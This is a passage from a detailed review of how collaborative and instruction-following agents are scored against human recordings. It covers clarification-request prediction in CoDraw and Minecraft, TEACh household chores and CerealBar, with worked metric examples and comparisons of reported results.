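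On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotator, partly because it explored sites and went back to check and correct its own work. A step-by-step comparison with a human recording would mark most of those extra steps as errors.

Later live results vary with the software around the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 runs on Online-Mind2Web used GPT-5 and completed 42.3% of tasks. *WebNavigator* (2026) reports 52.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

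A live test can still be scored too strictly. Xue and colleagues also reproduce results from WebArena, which runs agents on working copies of websites and uses programs to check the outcome. In one sample, people judged that Claude 3.7 had succeeded in 55.1% of its attempts, but the official checks passed only 30.8%.

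## Predicting when a follower asks for clarification

The Minecraft test does not cover the choice between building and asking, but other researchers test that choice separately. They give a model the same kind of history and world state, and it predicts whether the human follower asked for clarification at that point.

### CoDraw

Much of this work uses CoDraw, a clip-art game that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017. The Teller sees a park scene made of 6 to 17 pieces of clip art. The Drawer has an empty canvas and a gallery of 28 pieces, and must choose the right ones and match their size, position and direction. The players take turns sending messages of up to 140 characters. The Teller can look at the Drawer's canvas only once per game. A program then compares the drawing with the original and gives a score from 0 to 5.

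About 62% of Drawers' messages are a single word, such as "ok" or "done". Kim and colleagues therefore built "silent" Drawers, which never send messages, and tested them on recorded instructions. They also had people draw from a replay of instructions written for somebody else. These people scored 3.83 on average, compared with 4.17 for pairs playing live and 3.39 for the best silent model, a small neural network. Kim and colleagues think people scored lower with the replay than in live play partly because they couldn't get answers to their questions.

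### Will the Drawer ask?

Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, had two annotators mark every Drawer message that asked for more information about an instruction. The 9,993 games contained 8,807 of these requests, which made up 11.4% of the Drawers' messages. Nearly 60% of the games contained none.

For each message from the Teller, the model receives the earlier dialogue, the new message and a picture of the canvas, and estimates the probability that the Drawer's reply is a clarification request. Madureira and Schlangen scored these estimates by average precision, which is high when the real requests get the highest probabilities. Random guessing would score 0.11. Their 2023 neural network scored 0.35, but it scored 0.99 at recognising requests that Drawers had already sent.

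Madureira and Schlangen then removed parts of the input to see what the model relied on. On the validation set, its average precision fell by 0.05 without the Teller's latest message and by 0.09 without the Drawer's earlier messages. Removing the Teller's earlier messages made almost no difference. They conclude that the model was probably using patterns in the Drawer's behaviour. It may have learned, for example, that someone who has already asked two questions is likely to ask another. Such a pattern helps predict when a particular person will ask, but an agent can't use it to judge whether an instruction is clear.

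In *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) later tested whether a model gets better at predicting clarification requests when it also learns to draw. They expected it to, because people often notice that an instruction is incomplete when they try to carry it out. The effect was small. A model that only predicted requests had an F1 score of 0.35, and models that also predicted the Drawer's actions scored between 0.31 and 0.39. The best score, 0.42, came from a model that saw the canvas before and after the human's latest changes. That model had access to what the human had just drawn, but a live agent would only have its own drawing.

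The models were better at identifying which piece of clip art a request was about, with an average precision of 0.70 for the basic model and 0.75 for one that had learned to draw. But this test used only turns where the human had asked something, so the models did not have to decide whether to ask.

### Acting or asking in Minecraft

Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, added the same decision to the Minecraft test. They sorted all 4,904 Builder messages into eight types. Two of these count as clarification questions: questions about an instruction, such as "what color?" (19% of messages), and questions about the whole task, such as "what are we building?" (5%). They then added items for points where the Builder sent a message instead of moving blocks. Their 2022 neural network had to predict whether the Builder would build, ask for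 clarification or send some other message:

| What the Builder did | Items | Predicted "build" | Predicted "ask" | Predicted "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved blocks | 1,616 | 93.8% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Asked for clarification | 163 | 22.1% | 63.8% | 14.1% |
| Sent another message | 366 | 35.8% | 36.9% | 27.3% |

The model was right on 80% of the items, but always predicting "build" would score 75%. It recognised 104 of the 163 clarification questions but predicted "ask" 309 times, so its precision was 34%. Its F1 score for asking was 0.44, close to the best CoDraw result.

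Some of the model's wrong predictions may have been reasonable. Shi and colleagues put questions that check finished work, such as "Is this the cross you wanted?", in a separate type, which counts as "other" in the test. These checks make up 21% of the Builders' messages. A model that predicted "ask" at one of these points would be marked wrong, even though the Builder did ask a question.

Shi and colleagues also trained a model to decide whether to ask for clarification and to choose the blocks. It recognised 61% of the clarification questions, but its F1 score for building was 28.4, compared with 35.0 for a model trained only to build. These building scores aren't comparable with the earlier Minecraft results, because the model received the human's actual previous moves before predicting each new one.

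### Giving the test to people

Low scores could mean that the models are weak, or that nobody could predict these decisions well from a recording. To find out, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) had three people do a similar task in a pilot study, reported in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*. The annotators were two student assistants from the researchers' laboratory and a volunteer who knew the first author. For each of 90 situations from CoDraw, they saw up to three turns of dialogue, the current drawing and the gallery. They picked drawing actions from menus and could type a clarification request. The original Drawer had asked for clarification in half of the situations.

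The annotators had an average F1 score of 0.51 when measured against the original Drawers' decisions. Individual annotators asked for clarification in 36% to 85% of the situations.

Madureira and Schlangen used two measures of agreement that allow for chance. Cohen's kappa compares two people:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators each ask for clarification in 45 of the 90 situations. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree in about half of the situations. If they agree in 54, or 60%, then κ = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

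Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but works for any number of people. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The three annotators had an alpha of 0.10, so they disagreed 90% as often as they would have by chance. With the original Drawer included as a fourth annotator, alpha fell to 0.02.

The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.18, and it fell to 0.06 when the original Drawer was included. If the second figure is also an average over all pairs, the pairs that include the original Drawer average about −0.06, which means the annotators did no better than chance at predicting when the original Drawer would ask for clarification.

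The annotators' F1 score fits this conclusion. Asking at random in 36% of the situations would give a score of about 0.42, and asking at random in 85% would give about 0.63. Three people asking at random at rates like the annotators' would average between 0.49 and 0.56.

Madureira and Schlangen describe 0.51 as not much above the best models' score, but the two tests contained different shares of requests. The table shows how much this affects F1:

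| Who was tested | Share of items with a request | F1 from always asking | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CoDraw model, 2024 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Minecraft model, 2022 | 8% | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| People on CoDraw, 2024 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The models scored well above a baseline of always asking for clarification, while the people scored below it. People who asked at random would score no more than 0.20 on a test where only 11% of the items had requests. The models may therefore predict these requests better than people do, perhaps because they trained on about 8,000 games and learned how Drawers tend to behave.

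### Listening to someone else's conversation

Madureira and Schlangen attribute the poor agreement to the annotators being overhearers. Two people in a conversation build up common ground, the things they both know they share. They choose their words to suit it and can check whether the other person has understood. An overhearer gets the same words but cannot influence what the speakers explain. Madureira and Schlangen cite 1989 experiments by the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark as evidence that overhearers understand a conversation differently from the people in it.

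A model tested on recordings is also an overhearer, and researchers sometimes say so in the prompt. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), for example, the prompts tell models that they are overhearing two people match objects and may not ask questions.

Madureira and Schlangen also distinguish between what a listener could ask about an instruction and what a particular listener needs to ask. In the shelf example, the giver requests two blue jars to the right of the red one. The follower could ask whether to leave a gap, whether the jars should touch, or which way the labels should face. The recorded follower needed to know only about the gap, and another might not have needed to ask anything. The recording shows one person's choice of question, which the instruction alone doesn't determine.

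Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, identified 2,274 opening instructions in CoDraw that mentioned a piece of clip art without giving its size. Only about 6% of the Drawers asked about the size. When the location was missing, about 24% asked about it. Those who didn't ask may have guessed or expected the Teller to give the detail later.

The pilot supports part of this argument, suggesting that people often disagree about when to ask, but it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from overhearing. Measuring this would require several people to reach the same point in a live conversation, which is very hard to arrange. The annotators agreed slightly more with each other than with the original Drawers, as expected under this argument. But with 90 situations, a single pair's kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference could be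 due to chance.

The pilot's design may also have lowered agreement. The annotators saw only a short stretch of dialogue and could not move pieces around on the canvas. Asking had no consequences for them, whereas a real Drawer had to wait for an answer. Madureira and Schlangen call the results preliminary and say a larger, more standardised study is needed. They also suggest showing people several possible requests and asking which would be acceptable. A test based on those judgements could give credit for more than one good question.

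In the replay experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who drew from someone else's instructions achieved 92% of the live score. This suggests that overhearers can often work out what to draw, even though the pilot's annotators could not predict when the original Drawer would ask for clarification.

### Asking when it helps

An agent only needs to ask for clarification when the answer would help it, not whenever a person would have asked. Madureira and Schlangen accept this point and, in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, recommend judging requests by their effect on the game as well as by comparison with human behaviour.

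Testoni and Fernández tested the idea with a small neural Drawer that could ask about the size of a piece. For each piece, it gave a probability to "small", "medium" and "large". They measured its uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.57. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is about 1.36. The Drawer asked a question such as "what size is the tree?" whenever the entropy exceeded a chosen threshold. A program answered from the original scene, and the Drawer then continued with the recorded instructions. These are the 2024 results:

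| When the Drawer asked about size | Questions per game | Correct sizes | Scene score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 76.9% | 3.31 |
| When the human Drawer had asked about size | Not given | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| When a model trained on human requests said to | Up to 1.5 | 80.1% | 3.34 |
| When entropy was above 1.1 | 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 |
| When entropy was above 0.3 | 3.5 | 87.3% | 3.40 |

Copying the timing of the humans' questions did not significantly improve the drawings. The model trained on human requests did about as well as one that asked the same number of questions at random times. The Drawer that used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask did better, even when it asked fewer questions.

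The comparison with human timing is not completely fair, because people seldom asked about size, so the Drawer had fewer chances to improve. Testoni and Fernández also looked only at games with at least one question. In those games, the questions raised size accuracy by 6 percentage points with human timing and by 10 to 11 with the entropy rule. The gain was even smaller when the questions used the humans' own wording instead of the template. This makes sense if the human asked about a piece whose size the model could already predict, rather than the one it was uncertain about.

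The scene score rose by at most 0.09, partly because size is only one of the things it measures. Allowing questions about direction as well raised the score to 3.46. The program also answered every question correctly, however many it was asked. A human Teller might find 3.5 questions about size in an eight-turn game excessive.

In recorded Minecraft dialogues, people sometimes don't ask a question that would have helped them. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, looked at 100 games in which linguists had marked ambiguous references. The Builders almost never asked about these directly, and usually acted first and then checked with a question such as "like that?". In one game, the Architect referred to "the previous one", and the Builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. A language model given the same dialogue asked which of two places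 the Architect meant. A test based on the Builder's next move would mark that question as wrong, although the answer would probably have prevented the mistake.

Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, asked a relevant question in 5 of the 16 cases where a phrase could refer to more than one thing in the building area, while the human Builders asked in none. The prompt told the models to ask for clarification if an instruction might be unclear. One person judged which questions were relevant. Madge and colleagues did not test whether the answers would have improved the building.

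### Scoring questions by their results

Newer tests are designed to measure whether a question was worth asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares the expected benefit of an answer with the user's effort in giving it. Suppose a follower is 70% sure that the jars should have no gap, and a correct placement scores 1 point and a wrong one 0. Asking raises the expected score from 0.7 to 1, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for interrupting the user is less than 0.3 points. The same level of doubt could justify a question about a medical diagnosis but not one about a game.

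In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a program calculates the benefit of asking a question in planning problems. The agent has most of the facts, but a simulated operator holds others and reveals them only in response to specific questions. For each hidden fact, the program calculates how much worse the plan could be without it. The test also includes facts that make no difference to the plan, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

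Other tests measure what happens after the agent asks. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a simulated user reveals only the missing information that the model requests, and a judge then scores the final answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports how often a search agent's questions are the right ones and how often a right question leads to progress. Both figures cover only the occasions when the agent asked, so they do not penalise an agent for failing to ask when it should have. This matters because the phone-operating agents tested in *iPrefBench* (2026) phrased their questions well but often failed to notice that they needed to ask.

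An evaluation can also give an agent too much credit for asking. When an agent asks for information it needs, *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates its result from three runs in which the same model had full information from the start. This avoids the need for a simulated user but assumes that one question would get the agent everything it was missing.

Scoring only the final result has the opposite problem, because an agent can succeed by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which the user's request could refer to more than one item on a website. The model Terra chose the right item in 23 of them. In 20 of those 23, reviewers apparently found that at least two items still fitted the request, given what Terra knew at the time. Terra did better than it would have by picking randomly between two items, so it may have used clues that the reviewers considered too weak. Even so, a user who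 wanted the other item would have received the wrong one without being asked.

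## Household tasks: scoring the changes a human made

TEACh, the corpus of household chores, uses state-based scoring. In its main test, the answer key is the set of changes that the human Follower caused between two messages. A team that examined the recordings in 2022 found that these changes often differed from what the chore required.

### Chores with a goal a program can check

Padmakumar and colleagues recorded the sessions in AI2-THOR, which simulates kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The Commander has a checklist of the remaining steps and can search for objects. The Follower, whom some papers call the Driver, has no checklist or search tool and must ask the Commander for this information. The Follower can pick up, put down, open, close, slice and pour things, and switch appliances on and off.

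The 12 types of chore range from watering a plant, which took Followers 52 actions on average, to preparing breakfast, which took 295. Each chore's goal is a set of properties that objects must have. Making coffee, for example, succeeds once the home contains a clean mug filled with coffee. Pairs succeeded in about 74% of attempts, and the published corpus contains 3,047 of the successful sessions.

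Even successful pairs took unnecessary steps. In one session, the Commander didn't realise at first that all the tissue boxes had to go on the same side table, and gave the Follower wrong instructions. In another, the Commander named the wrong place for a mug, and the Follower had to ask for help after searching.

### Three tests from one corpus

Padmakumar and colleagues proposed three tests:

| Test | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
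|---|---|---|
| Execution from Dialogue History (EDH) | Messages and actions up to a cut | Continue until the point where somebody sent the next message |
| Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD) | The session's whole dialogue and the starting state | Carry out the whole chore |
| Two-Agent Task Completion (TATC) | No recorded dialogue | Play both roles, with one agent in each |

The first test uses partial tasks. The second uses whole tasks, and the agent reads every correction and answer before it moves, which a live follower could not do.

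For the two-agent test, the researchers spent about 150 hours writing rules for a Commander and a Follower. Together, the two agents completed 24.4% of the sessions. They made coffee about half the time but never toast, a sandwich or breakfast, because the researchers had no working rules for some of the steps. The Commander's messages were strings of commands such as "Forward Forward TurnRight", so the result doesn't show whether an agent can understand ordinary language.

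### How a partial task is scored

A partial item is a tuple of the state of the home at the cut (S<sup>E</sup>), the history of messages and actions (A<sub>H</sub>), the human Follower's next actions (A<sub>R</sub><sup>I</sup>), and the changes those actions made (F<sup>E</sup>). The history must include at least one message, and the Follower must handle at least one object before the item ends. After an early release, Padmakumar and colleagues filtered the answer keys to keep only changes that advanced the chore.

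The average item covers about 20 actions, roughly five of which involve handling an object. The agent acts in the simulator until it decides to stop, reaches 1,000 steps or fails at 30 actions. If Ê is the set of changes it has made by then, the two main scores are:

Success = 1 if Ê includes every change in F<sup>E</sup>, and 0 otherwise

Goal-condition success = (number of changes in F<sup>E</sup> that are also in Ê) / (number of changes in F<sup>E</sup>)

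Each also has a length-weighted version, which lowers the score *m* of an agent that takes more actions than the human did:

Length-weighted *m* = *m* × L<sub>human</sub> / max(L<sub>human</sub>, L<sub>agent</sub>)

Suppose a human Follower rinses a mug, puts it in the coffee machine, switches the machine on and then sends a message, all in 20 actions. The answer key might contain four changes: the mug is clean, it is in the machine, it is full of coffee, and the machine is on. Three invented agents would score as follows:

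| What the agent does | Actions | Success | Goal-condition success | Length-weighted goal-condition success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes coffee and leaves the machine on | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes coffee and switches the machine off | 25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Makes coffee, leaves the machine on and opens every cupboard | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three agents made the coffee, but the tidiest one fails because the "goal conditions" in this test are the changes the human made, regardless of what the chore's own definition requires. The scores also measure only recall, so opening every cupboard lowers the third agent's score only by making its run longer. The first agent gets no bonus for being twice as fast as the human.

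One real session shows how a detour can become part of the answer key. The pair had to boil a potato, and the Follower cleared out the sink to make room for a pot that turned out not to fit. The first item checks whether the agent has moved the potato, the pot and the things from the sink to where the human put them. An agent that used a cup to fill the pot from the start might leave some of those things where they were, and would then fail. The next item is much closer to the chore itself and requires a pot of water on the stove with a boiled potato in it.

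The published length-weighted scores need careful reading. On whole tasks in familiar rooms, Padmakumar and colleagues report a goal-condition score of 1.4% for their model and a length-weighted score of 4.8%. The length-weighting formula can only lower an item's score, so they must have averaged the items differently, perhaps by counting longer sessions more heavily.

### Changes that nobody asked for

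In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) counted how many partial items in the validation set contained changes by the human Followers that had no direct connection to the dialogue. All the items had already been through the filter.

| Change in the answer key | Counted among | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine on or off | Coffee chores | 47.7% | 47.5% |
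| Stove or microwave on or off | Chores that may need heating | 35.6% | 28.3% |
| Tap on or off | Chores that may need water | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| Object picked up but not put down | All chores | 25.5% | 23.4% |
| Any of these | All chores | 39.0% | 35.6% |

The coffee machine is the clearest case. The chore does not require it to stay on, and Min and colleagues point out that switching it off after use is better. But if the human left it on, an agent that switches it off fails the item. The filter probably missed such cases because switching the machine on advances the chore, even though leaving it on does not.

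The objects that were picked up but not put down are less clearly a fault. A Follower who picks up a mug and then types "got it, what next?" ends one item still holding the mug, which is normal partway through a task. Min and colleagues don't say how many cases were like this, so the 36% to 39% may overstate how often the key contains a real mistake.

They also checked items by hand and found that the Followers' actions did not fit the dialogue in 22% to 25% of them. In one example, the Commander asks for a slice of tomato and says where the knife is, but the Follower does other things and only later asks "knife?". In another, the Follower picks up a knife that nobody had mentioned, looks up and down, and puts it back.

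### Partial tasks and whole tasks

Min and colleagues compared scores on partial and whole tasks for two agents, E.T. (Episodic Transformer) and FILM. Padmakumar and colleagues trained E.T. by behaviour cloning to predict the next action from the dialogue, what the agent has seen and its past actions. FILM turns the dialogue into a plan, builds a map of the home and uses separate components to carry out the plan.

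Later systems have had closer scores on the two tests. *DANLI* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to predict subgoals and a planning program to work out the actions. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HELPER, which shows GPT-4 a few similar examples and then has it write a short program for the chore. The paper also reported scores for JARVIS, a 2022 system that predicts subgoals and uses a map.

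These are the success rates in rooms absent from the training data:

| System | Partial tasks | Whole tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. (2021) | 7.8% | 0.5% | 16 |
| JARVIS (2022) | 15.8% | 1.8% | 9 |
| FILM (2022) | 10.2% | 2.9% | 3.5 |
| DANLI (2022) | 17.0% | 8.0% | 2 |
| HELPER (2023) | 17.4% | 13.7% | 1.3 |

These are all validation scores. *Simulating User Agents for Embodied Conversational-AI* (2024), which uses the recordings to model the Commander, notes that the test sets are not public.

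Success on partial tasks poorly predicts success on whole tasks. JARVIS scores more than five points higher than FILM on partial tasks but lower on whole ones. HELPER's success rate is less than two points higher than JARVIS's on partial tasks but more than seven times as high on whole ones.

Partial tasks inflate scores because they are short and start from a home that the human has already prepared. If the human has found the mug, washed it and carried it to the table, the agent may only have to put it down. Min and colleagues describe some of these tasks as nearly deterministic. An agent that acted at random completed none of the whole tasks but 1.3% of the partial tasks in new rooms, mostly ones that needed a single action with a large object, such as putting something on a countertop.

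The same items penalise an agent that skips the human's unneeded changes, but this can't explain most of the failures. An agent that failed every item with such a change and got everything else right would still score about 64% in new rooms, whereas HELPER scored only 17.4%.

Whole tasks avoid at least some of this penalty, but the two papers describe their scoring differently. Padmakumar and colleagues compare the agent's changes with the difference between the first and last recorded states. That difference could still include a machine the human left on. Min and colleagues say the required subtasks don't depend on what the human did, so an agent that slices the tomato correctly succeeds whatever steps it takes.

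E.T.'s 7.8% is a generous figure because it is the score of the best of six versions on the validation items. On test items in new rooms, the same version scored 3.9%, the lowest of the six and slightly below a version that was given the images but none of the dialogue (4.2%). E.T. completed only 0.2% of whole tasks in the test set, still far below its score on partial tasks.

DANLI and HELPER have almost the same success rate on partial tasks, but their length-weighted rates are 7.2% and 2.9%, which means HELPER takes much longer routes. Sarch and colleagues attribute part of this to errors in judging distance, which made the agent spend more time mapping the home. Giving HELPER the true distances raised its length-weighted success on whole tasks from 1.6% to 2.9%. Human detours also affect these scores, because a Follower who wanders leaves a longer reference path, so the agent is penalized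 less for a long route.

### Pointless habits in the cloned model

Some of the humans' unnecessary actions do not affect the answer key. If a Follower puts a cup down and picks it up again, the home is unchanged. Similarly, if a Minecraft Builder places a block and then removes it, the net actions include neither step. But a model trained by behaviour cloning still learns from these actions.

Min and colleagues counted how often people and three agents did these things in new rooms. The third agent, Symbiote, uses a language model trained on the human Followers' subgoals and has separate components for mapping and movement.

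| Behaviour | Human Followers | E.T. | Symbiote | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an object down and picks it up again | 28.3% | 47.1% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Opens and closes the same object | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Switches an object off and on again | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Handles an object unrelated to the chore | 13.6% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 12.1% |

E.T. put something down and picked it up again in 47.1% of its tasks, well above the human rate. It often got stuck, repeating the same useless actions ten or more times, sometimes until the task ended. The model learned this sequence from human Followers without learning the reason for it. Some Followers were probably correcting a bad placement, since Padmakumar and colleagues list difficulty placing objects as a common cause of failed sessions.

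Copying human mistakes is therefore only part of the explanation. E.T. greatly exaggerated one common habit, putting an object down and picking it up again, and almost never showed a rarer one, switching things off and on. The long loops suggest that once the model had put an object down and picked it up, those recent actions made it more likely to do so again. Human Followers who repeat themselves eventually notice and stop, so recordings contain few examples of how to get out of a loop after ten repetitions.

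Avoiding low-level cloning did not prevent every kind of error. Symbiote rarely repeated pointless actions, but it handled unrelated objects more often than E.T. did.

### Answers that no agent used

A Follower often needs to ask where something is, and the dialogue then contains the answer. To test whether agents used these answers, Min and colleagues selected the items in which the human took a relevant object out of something closed, such as a cabinet. These made up 23% of items in familiar rooms and 25% in new ones. An agent passed the stricter test only if it succeeded by using the information about the object's location.

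| Agent | Success, familiar rooms | Success, new rooms | Success using the answer, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 9.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Symbiote | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FILM | 9.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

The agents that succeeded must have done so another way. For example, if the Commander says that a fork is in the cabinet to the left of the refrigerator, an agent might take a different fork from the table. The ordinary score counts this as a success, which would be right in many homes but not for a user who wanted the fork in the cabinet.

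The measure is indirect because Min and colleagues found these items from the human's actions, not from the questions. Some Followers may have opened the cabinet without asking anything. Still, all three agents scored zero, which is strong evidence that they weren't following directions of this kind.

In *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) labelled the purpose of each message to make the dialogue easier to use. The labels raised success on partial tasks by up to two points.

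### Should agents avoid imitation?

Min and colleagues conclude that "imitation learning should be avoided" and that researchers should test whether agents achieve goals, not whether they follow a person's procedure. The first recommendation goes further than their evidence. FILM avoids E.T.'s repetitive actions and completes more whole tasks, but it also has a map and hand-designed components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. Symbiote learned its subgoals from the same human sessions and rarely repeated pointless actions, so the results are stronger evidence against copying every small action than against learning from people.

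A later experiment supports this narrower reading. In *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories*, Sarch, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 different kinds of examples before it attempted whole tasks in new rooms. The agent had perfect information about the objects around it.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Unedited human sessions | 26.5% |
| Examples written by experts | 34.5% |
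| Corrected sessions | 35.1% |

GPT-4V corrected sessions by removing mistakes and adding explanations of the steps. A person then watched an agent try the new version and described what went wrong. Unedited human sessions, including their mistakes, more than doubled the success rate compared with no demonstrations, and corrected sessions raised it further. This further gain may not come only from removing mistakes, since the corrected sessions also contain explanations and the researchers kept only 122 of the 250 sessions they started with.

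The advice on testing also has a limit, which Min and colleagues partly acknowledge when they remark that an ideal evaluation would capture both "actions in context" and "task success". A whole-task score measures only task success. It doesn't show whether the agent picked up the fork the Commander meant, or whether it waited when the Commander had asked for only one step. A partial item at least starts the agent mid-conversation, with a particular request pending.

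TEACh already contains what a fairer partial test needs. The Commander's checklist comes from a program that reports which steps of the chore are complete at any moment. Researchers could score an agent by the steps it completes after the cut and ignore the state of the coffee machine. They would still have to judge from the dialogue which of those steps the Commander had asked for by then.

### Results since 2023

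Whole-task scores have risen only slightly since HELPER. Sarch, Somani and colleagues (2024) extended HELPER to four household benchmarks in *HELPER-X* and reached 14.5% in new rooms. They list 13.2% for ECLAIR, a 2023 system trained on the TEACh sessions. These results are weak evidence about current models because HELPER-X used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Chun, Choi and colleagues (2026) still use TEACh in *Functional Cache Grafting*, but their results can't be compared with the earlier ones because they built their own series of tasks from it, in which objects and goals can change along the way.

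Much of the difficulty lies in seeing the home correctly. When Sarch and colleagues gave HELPER perfect information about objects and distances, told it why its actions failed and allowed more failed attempts, its success on whole tasks rose from 13.7% to 30.2%. A low TEACh score can therefore come from an agent that understood the dialogue but couldn't find an object it needed.

HELPER could also ask whether it had missed anything when it had apparently finished a task. The reply named the missing steps, and HELPER tried again. Two rounds of this feedback, which no recording could have supplied, raised success from 13.7% to 17.5%, or from 30.2% to 37.8% with perfect information.

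## CerealBar: recorded games and live games side by side

Suhr and colleagues introduced the card game CerealBar in 2019. They tested an automated follower on recorded games and then had people play new games with it, which allows a direct check on the offline scores.

### The game

A leader and a follower walk around a landscape of trees, ponds and houses, with cards scattered on the ground. Each card shows one to three copies of a shape in a single colour. The players collect sets of three cards that all differ in shape, colour and number. Stepping on a card selects it, and stepping on it again deselects it. When the selected cards form a set, the pair scores a point and new cards appear. The pair also gets extra turns, though fewer with each set.

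The leader sees the whole map and can take five steps per turn, while the follower sees only what is ahead but can take ten. A leader who did everything alone would waste most of the pair's steps. Only the leader can write, so the follower never has to decide whether to ask for clarification. Both players can collect cards, so the leader can fetch a card that is hard to describe.

Leaders often queue several instructions, but the follower sees only one at a time and must mark it as done before seeing the next. Each item runs from when the follower sees an instruction until they mark it as done, even if that takes several turns. This gives items a clearer end than in Minecraft, where any message cuts the item off. The answer key can still contain the follower's misunderstandings.

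Suhr and colleagues collected 1,526 games from online workers and kept 1,202, which contain 23,979 instructions. They dropped games in which followers had probably not marked instructions properly, such as those where followers took very long series of actions before marking an instruction as done. The training set has 960 games, the development set 120 and the test set 122.

### Three ways to run a recorded game

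After a mistake, the rest of a recorded game may no longer make sense. If the follower selects the wrong card, the recorded leader carries on as if nothing had happened, and the next sets can't be completed. When Suhr and colleagues ran their best model through whole games, 82% of the instructions in the development set became impossible to follow because of earlier errors. They compared three ways of running the test:

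- In single-instruction evaluation, the agent starts each instruction from the state the human follower had reached.
- In whole-interaction evaluation, the agent starts at the beginning of the game and continues from its own results.
- In cascaded evaluation, the agent starts once at every instruction in the game, each time from the human's state, and continues from its own results to the end.

Suppose a game has four instructions: pick up the yellow heart, walk to the pond, pick up the two green stars, and pick up the three red squares. The three cards form a set, so the human follower scores one point. An instruction counts as followed if the selected cards and the follower's final position match the recording.

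An agent fails only the second instruction, because it steps on a blue card on its way to the pond. It follows the other three correctly from the human's state, so its single-instruction score is 3/4. In the whole game, the blue card stays selected and the cards never match the recording again. The agent follows 1/4 of the instructions and scores no points. Cascaded evaluation gives four runs:

| Starting instruction | Remaining instructions followed | Remaining points scored |
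|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.50 |

A second agent also fails only the second instruction, but it stops short of the pond and finds its way to the green stars from there. Its single-instruction score is again 3/4. It follows 3/4 of the instructions in the whole game and scores the point. Its cascaded scores, 0.85 for instructions and 1 for points, reflect its ability to recover.

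For a game with n instructions, the cascaded score for instructions followed is

(1/n) × Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub> / (n − j + 1)

where c<sub>j</sub> is the number of instructions the agent follows in the run that starts at instruction j. For a whole test set, Suhr and colleagues average over all the runs from all the games, so longer games count more.

This formula gives late instructions much more weight than early ones, since the last instruction appears in every run and is the only one in the shortest run. In a game of four instructions, the last accounts for 52% of the score and the first for 6%. An agent that failed only the last instruction would score 0.48, less than the agent that stepped on the blue card and spoiled the rest of its game.

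Cascaded evaluation is still an offline test, since the recorded leader never reacts to the blue card.

### Scores on the recordings

The 2019 follower is a neural network that first estimates which places on the map to visit, which cards to select and what to avoid, then turns this plan into steps. Unlike a human follower, it sees the whole map. The table gives results for the development set, averaged over three training runs for each version of the network. The baseline is a simpler network that produces actions directly from the instruction and map.

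| Follower (2019) | Cards match | Cards and position match | All actions match | Points per whole game | Cascaded: instructions | Cascaded: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 58.2% | 32.6% | 15.8% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| – without recovery examples | 59.4% | 32.0% | 15.7% | 0.65 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| – without joint training of the two stages | 43.6% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 0.65 | 14.1% | 9.2% |
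| – without the instructions | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.24 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Baseline network | 35.3% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 0.20 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Human's recorded actions | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 6.58 | 98.5% | 97.9% |

The first three columns use single instructions but differ in strictness. The full model ended with the same cards and in the same position as the human on 32.6% of instructions, but it took exactly the same actions on only 15.8%. About half of the matching end states therefore came from a different sequence of actions.

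The results also support cascaded evaluation. Training the two stages together made almost no difference to points per whole game (0.66 against 0.65), but the version without joint training was much worse at single instructions, and its cascaded score for points was only half as high. Both versions usually failed so early in a whole game that the rest of the recording provided little information about them.

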